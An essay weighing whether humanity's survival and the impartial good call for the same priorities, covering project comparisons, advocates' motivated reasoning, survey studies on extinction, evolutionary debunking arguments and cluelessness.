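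Under this definition, most AI safety work counts as improving the future, as MacAskill noted on the EA Forum. Someone could think stopping superintelligence from killing us all is the most important task in the world and still vote against the statement. Cotton-Barratt did roughly this, since he thought AI risk deserved the most attention but would mostly not lead to extinction in the relevant sense. Another voter, William Kiely, ignored the definition and voted in favour. Two people who wanted to fund the same project could therefore vote on opposite sides, so even an exact vote count would be hard to interpret.

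Definitions affect the S and F model in a similar way. Suppose S is 80%, F is 10%, and half of the 20% risk comes from an AI takeover that would create 0.05% of the best feasible value. If we raised that estimate to 0.2%, the takeover would no longer count as a near-total loss. S would rise to 90%, F would fall to about 8.9%, and the ratio of the two problems would increase from 36 to 92, although our view of the future would hardly have changed.

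### Sorting the projects

Specific projects are easier to compare than the two aims in general. The table gives a rough judgement of how much five kinds of work could contribute to survival, in each sense of the word, and to the quality of the future if we survive.

| Work | People now alive | Humanity | Earth-originating intelligent life | Quality of surviving futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing AI takeover | Large | Large | Small | Large |
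| Pandemic defence | Large | Moderate | Depends on whether another species would replace us | Small |
| Refuges | Very small | Moderate | Depends on whether another species would replace us | Small or unclear |
| Treatment of digital minds | Small | Small | Very small | Potentially very large |
| Space governance | Small | Small | Small | Large if early claims last |

Pandemic defence and refuges are the clearest cases of work for survival. At the symposium, Mogensen suggested that an engineered pandemic may be the main way Earth-originating intelligent life could end, because he finds it plausible that no other species would develop anything like human culture. MacAskill thinks another species probably would. If he is right, both kinds of work are less important for the impartial good but no less important for humans.

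The treatment of digital minds is at the other extreme. One voter in the discussion thread warned that the expected value of the future could be very bad if we treat digital minds as we now treat livestock. Giving them good lives would do little to help humans survive, so someone who cared only about survival would have no reason to spend money on it, except perhaps to make rebellion less likely. Space governance is similar, because rules about who may claim other star systems could shape the far future but wouldn't protect people from a pathogen.

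Preventing AI takeover does well on both aims, and it is also where much of the existing effort goes. Dan Keys, commenting on Tremlett's announcement, argued that this seemingly suspicious coincidence isn't so strange, because avoiding a single hazard can be the best thing to do for both your survival and your quality of life. A serious car crash could kill you or leave you with a much worse life. So could a serious illness, or losing a war to conquerors who might kill or enslave you.

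The comparison is useful because it gives a reason to expect the overlap. AI takeover could determine both whether we live and who controls everything afterwards, so a single hazard could dominate both S and F. But two aims that share a hazard can still favor different measures against it. In car crashes, for example, a head restraint prevents many neck injuries but few deaths, while other safety features mostly save lives.

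Work on AI takeover divides in the same way. One project might develop better methods of containing AI systems that we can't trust. Another might work on what MacAskill and Trammell call the alignment target, the values we try to give AI. They want a target that would lead to a good future even if the system escaped our control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first project would raise S by 0.5 percentage points and leave F unchanged, while the second would raise both by 0.1 points. If S is 80% and F is 10%, the first is worth 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005, and the second is worth 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0009. The second project does nearly twice as much for the impartial good, even though it raises S by only a fifth as much.

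Some people think that few projects differ this much. *jackva's Quick takes* objects to the whole debate week because few interventions predictably serve one aim and not the other, and because arguing about extinction versus other losses could put off potential allies. *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes* goes further and suggests that projects that serve both aims are also the best way to improve the future. Cotton-Barratt expects near-best futures to come from a good process of reflection, which would need better tools for reasoning and coordination than we have now. Those tools would also help us avoid extinction. He thinks that spreading good values, or studying how to prevent the worst futures, would achieve less.

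If Cotton-Barratt is right, someone pursuing the impartial good and someone pursuing survival could both fund tools for reasoning and coordination, but they might want different versions. For survival, tools that help governments notice a new pathogen and agree on a response could be enough. For the impartial good, the tools would also have to help people discover that they were wrong about what is valuable. That is harder to test, and fewer customers would pay for it.

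## Is our belief in convergence a product of wanting to live?

Nearly everyone who argues that survival serves the impartial good also wants to survive. Lewis discusses this kind of problem in the second half of his essay on Oliver and Eleanor. Oliver loved opera before anyone mentioned human welfare, so he had a motive to conclude that opera was best for welfare too. People who work on extinction risk want to live and want their children to live, and many have built careers on the cause.

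Lewis thinks Oliver could be biased and still be right, and that rejecting a claim because of where it came from is a fallacy. But he thinks Eleanor would be unwise to ignore Oliver's motive. He compares her to someone who is unsure whether God exists and hears the case for God's existence from a friendly Christian apologist. The apologist has probably slanted the evidence towards her side, so a listener who finds her persuasive should discount some of what she says.

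One reason for the discount is that advocates can choose which arguments to present. Suppose any single argument for a false claim has a 20% chance of looking convincing. Someone who tries ten independent arguments and presents the best one will have a convincing one 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). So even if Eleanor finds no mistake in what she hears, she would probably have heard something equally convincing if the claim were false.

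### How much is an advocate's word worth?

Suppose Eleanor starts with a 5% credence that the same option is best for both aims. An attached reasoner, who already favours that option, says that it is best for both 90% of the time when this is true and 50% of the time when it is false. After hearing him say so, her credence should be

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.045 ÷ 0.52

or about 9%. An unattached reasoner also says so 90% of the time when it is true, but only 5% of the time when it is false. Hearing it from her should raise Eleanor's credence to 0.045 ÷ 0.0925, or about 49%. Both reasoners are equally good at noticing a real coincidence. They differ only in how often they claim one that isn't there.

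If Eleanor can't tell whether the reasoner she is listening to is attached or unattached, and thinks the two equally likely, her credence should rise to about 15%. Five attached reasoners who reached their views independently would move her about as much as one unattached reasoner, but people with the same attachment tend to read and repeat the same arguments.

A starting probability of 5% may be about right for opera and welfare, but survival and the impartial good are much more closely related. If their correlation is 0.9 and there are about 70 options, the chance that one option is best for both is about 50% before we consider any arguments. The table shows how much the starting probability matters.

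| Credence before | After an attached reasoner asserts convergence | After an unattached reasoner does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 49% |
| 20% | 31% | 82% |
| 50% | 64% | 95% |

So someone could distrust every advocate of work on extinction risk and still think convergence more likely than not. We can use our knowledge of the bias to decide how little weight to give the advocates' views, but we need other evidence to judge how likely convergence is before we consider those views.

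Some advocates argue for a view without having deceived themselves into believing it. A reader of Lewis's essay, who ran a group that encourages charitable giving, replied that people often asked her to defend the fight against extreme poverty as the best cause, although she was deeply uncertain. She thought people who regularly make the best case for one view can come to believe it more than they should. Eleanor should give little weight to an assertion made on request, however honest the person is.

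### Beliefs that don't change

Eleanor may have the same problem. Lewis suggests that she should be suspicious if she adopts a very different goal and her views about what to do stay the same. He gives the example of people who become convinced that the far future matters overwhelmingly and then conclude that the animal or poverty charities they already supported are the best way to improve it.

They usually argue that their charity has some good effects on the far future, perhaps because kindness to animals spreads, and that any direct attempt to improve the far future is speculative. Both points may be true, but the argument tends to end there, which Lewis thinks suggests what he calls motivated stopping. An animal charity's effects on the far future are speculative too, and nobody has shown that they are less so, or that animal welfare is a better proxy for a good future than the alternatives.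 Even if it were, the animal projects that do most for the far future should differ somewhat from those that do most for animals now, yet advocates usually recommend the same ones.

All of Lewis's examples about the far future concern people who resisted working on it directly. He admitted that he couldn't think of good examples among far-future causes, and suspected either his own bias or a selection effect. Few people had heard of those causes, and he thought their supporters would make the same mistakes more often if the causes were better known.

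Suppose a donor funds underground shelters because she can't bear the thought of humanity ending. She then becomes convinced that she should pursue the impartial good. She reasons that shelters protect whatever good the future may hold and that nobody can predict how good that will be, so she keeps funding them. She hasn't compared shelters with work on the treatment of digital minds, or asked which kind of shelter would leave the survivors with the best institutions. If she had done both and shelters had still come first, there would be much less reason to suspect that her conclusion came from wanting humanity to survive.

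Oliver could answer that opera lovers know more about opera, so their agreement reflects expertise. Lewis suggests some ways to tell expertise from bias. We could check whether insiders make better predictions in related areas, whether better thinkers tend to move towards the view or away from it, and whether the order in which people learn about two subjects affects what they conclude. The last test would suit survival well. Suppose people who worried about extinction before they heard of the impartial good were much more likely to say the two aims converge than people who learned about them in the opposite order. Then at least one group would be biased.

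The test of where people move is harder to interpret. Lewis had the impression that more people moved from global poverty to far-future causes than the other way, which might suggest that the arguments favour the far future. But far more people have heard of global poverty, so most of those who might like either cause will come across poverty first. We could therefore see the same movement even if the arguments for focusing on poverty were better.

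### What do people dislike about extinction?

If people value humanity's survival because they want to live, they should care more about the deaths extinction would involve than about the future it would prevent. The reverse should hold if they value survival for the sake of the future. Schubert and colleagues tested this with their version of Parfit's comparison.

In one study, participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in the expected order then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Those who chose the second and third found extinction uniquely bad, because going from 80% to 100% adds fewer deaths than going from none to 80% but ends humanity's future.

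The researchers also varied the description. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, the researchers reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth, they told participants that unless everyone died, humanity would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

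| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples contained 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The rise in the sterility version was not statistically significant in the American sample.

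Schubert and colleagues conclude that people who get no prompt focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long term. That fits the suspicion that ordinary concern about extinction is mostly concern for the people who would die. But the future matters to many of them once they think about it, and so does its quality, since many more people found extinction uniquely bad in the utopia version than after the reminder. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which we wouldn't expect if that judgement were simply a gut reaction.

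An earlier survey of 183 Americans is harder to interpret. About 78% said human extinction would be bad, and the better they expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be, with a correlation of 0.51. They may have judged extinction by the future it would prevent. But people who hate the idea of extinction might also convince themselves that the future will be good, and cheerful people might be inclined towards both views. The utopia version shows that beliefs about the future can affect judgements about extinction, but it can't rule out an effect in the other direction.

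The people devoted to reducing existential risk were the most likely to find extinction uniquely bad, and the promise of utopia made no significant difference to them. They may already have assumed that the future would be good, or they may value survival regardless of how good the future is. None of these versions described a bad future. We could learn more by telling participants that the survivors' descendants would live in lasting misery, because someone who wants humanity to survive for the sake of the impartial good should then change their mind.

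### Did evolution make us optimists?

Buhler (2025), in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, offers a deeper reason for suspicion. To decide whether reducing existential risk is good in the long run, we have to weigh considerations about animals, digital minds, aliens and much else. Two experts who know all the arguments could still disagree because they have different intuitions about how much each one counts. Buhler calls these intuitions judgement calls, and asks whether the optimists' intuitions come from a source that tends to produce true beliefs.

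Buhler suggests that optimists may have got their intuitions from evolution. People who felt hopeful about humanity's future may have had more children, or tried harder to stay alive, whether or not their hope was justified. If this explains why optimists weigh the arguments as they do, their intuitions are poor evidence about whether the future will be good. Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument. Buhler thinks his version is valid but perhaps not strong, and he stresses that it doesn't support pessimism. At most, it removes a reason to believe that survival is good.

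In an earlier post, *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, Buhler made a broader argument against anyone who thinks they know which actions improve the far future. Natural selection worked against those of our ancestors who made basic errors in logic, but not against those who were wrong about the total effect of their actions on the universe. We might have evolved good judgement about the far future as a by-product of other abilities, but he thinks that would be a lucky coincidence.

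Cody Fenwick replied in a comment on the later post that nobody has shown that optimism about the long-term future is heritable or that evolution favoured it. One could just as easily tell the opposite story, in which pessimists noticed dangers that optimists missed. Fenwick found it more plausible that evolution made people want sex and care for their children than that it shaped their intuitions about population ethics. Many people also see nothing good in creating extra happy people, which would be strange if evolution had given us all a strong bias towards creating them.

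Buhler answered that most people with that intuition aren't longtermists, and that he was asking where longtermists' beliefs come from. But evolution shaped everyone's ancestors, so Fenwick seems right that ordinary people's views are relevant. The surveys support Fenwick. When asked whether a new happy person makes the world better, Americans gave an average answer of 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. Without a prompt, only about a fifth of the public found extinction uniquely bad. If most people don't share the longtermists' judgement, the longtermists' own arguments, friends and careers probably explain more of that judgement than evolution does. Those influences are closer to Lewis's kind of bias, and they're easier to check.

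Yetter-Chappell objected to debunking arguments in general. He calls them "a sideshow" and thinks we should examine the reasons for and against a belief directly. Evolution also disposed us to think that pain is bad, and we don't give up that belief when we learn why we have it. If pain is bad, evolution led us towards the truth, and it may have done so again if humanity's survival is good. He added that moral truths don't cause anything, so every moral belief has a causal explanation that doesn't mention its truth. An argument that relied only on this would undermine all moral beliefs.

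Buhler asked what two people should do if they have examined all the reasons and still disagree. Yetter-Chappell thought there would probably be nothing left to discuss, because there's no neutral way to show whose starting points are better. On this view, each can reasonably keep their own, and one of them may simply be lucky. This position is consistent, but it gives Eleanor no way to decide if she has no strong intuition of her own. Buhler quotes an earlier paper by the philosopher Guy Kahane, who thinks that a belief's origin matters most when there are no more reasons to consider.

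The comparison with pain is also limited, because we know from experience what pain is like but nobody has experienced the far future. Whether that future will be good depends partly on facts about factory farms, digital minds and aliens that our ancestors' instincts couldn't have reflected. Fear of death would have helped our ancestors survive whether their distant descendants were going to flourish or suffer. That fear could still lead us to the right answer about survival, but it isn't much evidence for that answer.

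### Would debunking leave the impartial good standing?

An impartial person might hope that evolution undermines only the survival aim, because natural selection produced our attachment to ourselves and our species, while the principle that everyone's good counts equally comes from reason. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer made a similar argument in 2012 about a question Sidgwick never settled, whether reason requires us to promote our own good or everyone's. They proposed that evolution explains why we favour ourselves and our families but can't explain belief in universal benevolence, so only universal benevolence remains as a requirement of reason.

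Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, replied that the principle is empty until we add a view about what is good for people. The belief that pain is bad has perhaps the most obvious evolutionary explanation of all our beliefs about what is good or bad, since a creature that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits partiality, it should also discredit the belief that pain is bad, leaving us with a duty to promote everyone's good and hardly any idea of what that good is.

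De Lazari-Radek and Singer could answer that the badness of pain seems true on careful reflection, wherever the belief came from. But people who favour their own children can say the same about partiality. So evolutionary explanations of our moral beliefs either undermine far more than Singer wants or fail to undermine partiality. Kahane also finds it odd to assume that removing all evolutionary influence from ethics would leave exactly the theory someone already defended, and Lewis would presumably find that suspicious too.

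The same problem arises for someone who dismisses the survival aim as an instinct but keeps the impartial good. If she thinks a civilisation of happy people is better than an empty universe, she relies on beliefs about happiness that evolution probably helped to shape. She can still argue that survival and the impartial good require different actions, but she needs the same kind of evidence about wellbeing, institutions and risk that she would need without the evolutionary argument.

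### What if nobody can tell?

Buhler's argument is one of several that lead to cluelessness, which is having no idea whether an action will do more good than harm overall. In a 2016 paper that his earlier post quotes, Greaves described a harmless version. Moving your hand might set off a chain of events that ends in a hurricane in Bangladesh, but so might keeping it still. The two possibilities are symmetrical, so we can ignore them. She contrasted this with complex cluelessness, in which there are real reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. One of her examples is whether the world has too many people or too few.

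Human survival may be a case of complex cluelessness. Buhler gives the example of a civilisation that might take our place if we died out. It might be wiser than ours because it was more advanced, or crueller because the civilisations that spread fastest care least about the suffering they cause. Buhler thinks we know too little to put the chance that it would be better than ours at 50%, the way we would with a fair coin.

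A numerical example shows why the difference matters. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a future in which we survive is worth either +1 or −1, and the evidence only narrows the chance of +1 to between 40% and 70%. The expected value of survival is then between −0.2 and +0.4. Under one common rule, we should prefer survival only if it is better than extinction across the whole range, and here it isn't. If the chance were exactly 50%, survival and extinction would be equally good, and a small extra benefit from survival would make it better. With the range, adding a benefit of 0.05 gives −0.15 to +0.45, so the rule still doesn't favor survival.

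We might hope that the considerations we haven't thought of point the same way as those we have. Tomasik gives the example of starting fights with strangers. Nearly every consideration he can think of counts against it, so most of the unknown ones probably do too. Buhler replies that the considerations that occur to us may not be representative. Tomasik's argument seems reasonable for fights, but it helps less with survival, because the considerations we know about are so divided.

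DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, develops this problem further. Unawareness means that many relevant futures have never occurred to us, which is different from being uncertain which of several possible futures will happen. If Riché is right that other civilisations would recover 84% of our resources, and they used them as well as we would, anyone who overlooked those civilisations would overestimate the value of our survival by a factor of about six. There may be other considerations of that size. DiGiovanni argues that our intuitions can't allow for these precisely enough, so impartial altruists should suspend judgement about which strategies have better consequences overall. *Cluelessness*, a later summary of the argument, points out that it doesn't affect reasons for acting other than impartial altruism, so what we do can still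 matter.

If DiGiovanni is right, the survival aim and the impartial good can neither converge nor conflict, because the impartial good doesn't rank our options at all. The argument is still disputed, and the EA Forum has held an essay competition for critiques of it, with a week of discussion (in the thread *Cluelessness Critiques Week*). One entry, *The Train to Arbitraryland*, objects that it's unclear where we should stop trusting our best guesses and start suspending judgement. DiGiovanni recognises some version of this problem, but thinks we have to stop trusting them somewhere before we reach the impartial good.

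Yetter-Chappell and DiGiovanni argued about this under Buhler's post. Yetter-Chappell thinks suspending judgement isn't automatically the responsible choice, since we may be failing to form a good judgement that we could have formed. He also thinks any method that leaves us neutral about whether everyone should die is unfit to guide important decisions. DiGiovanni replied that a strong intuition about a decision isn't evidence about its effects on the whole universe.

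Another commenter, JoA, noticed that "everyone dies" combines two things, the death of everyone alive and the absence of future people. It would be very strange to be unsure whether the deaths would be terrible, but much less strange to be unsure whether the absence of future people would be bad. Yetter-Chappell accepted the distinction but said we can be very uncertain about the future and still be confident that humanity's continuation is good in expectation.

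JoA's distinction suggests a test for anyone who thinks that survival is best for the impartial good. Would she be just as sure that preventing extinction should come first if she became convinced that nobody can tell whether the far future will be good? If so, her confidence probably doesn't depend on the impartial argument. She may have excellent reasons to prevent extinction other than the one she gave, such as saving eight billion lives.

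### Suspicion in the other direction

People who reject convergence have motives too. Someone who has spent years working on animal suffering may find it easy to believe that the future will be full of it. Researchers who have founded a new field for improving the future would like that field to matter, and surprising conclusions attract more attention than familiar ones. Lewis warns that accusations of bias are easy to return. In his example, Oliver might say that Eleanor doubts the opera only because she has a narrow idea of what is good. Kahane observes that authors' opinions about which beliefs evolution can explain tend to match what they already thought about ethics.

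The same arithmetic applies to contrarians. Suppose Eleanor gives convergence a 50% chance and then hears a contrarian deny it. If he denies it 95% of the time when it is false and 60% of the time when it is true, her credence should fall only to about 39%. A denial from the unattached reasoner in the earlier example should lower it to about 10%.

People can also be motivated to believe something true. Fear of cancer makes people want to believe that cancer research works, and some of it does. We can test treatments without first losing our fear of cancer. Claims about the far future are much harder to test, so motives can influence our beliefs about it more. But we can still ask how much a particular project would reduce risk and what else it would change, and an advocate's wish to live doesn't affect the answer.

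Wanting to live should also lead people to make fairly specific mistakes: caring more about their own survival than that of Earth-originating intelligent life, and favouring projects that bring benefits in their own lifetimes. In Bostrom's example with a 20% initial risk, waiting 29 years to launch superintelligence gives humanity a much better chance, but the average person now alive loses more than 400 expected years of life. A wish to live could hardly explain why someone who accepted those figures still wanted to wait. But many supporters of a long delay don't accept them and expect a launch to kill them, so their own interests and their concern for humanity both favour waiting.
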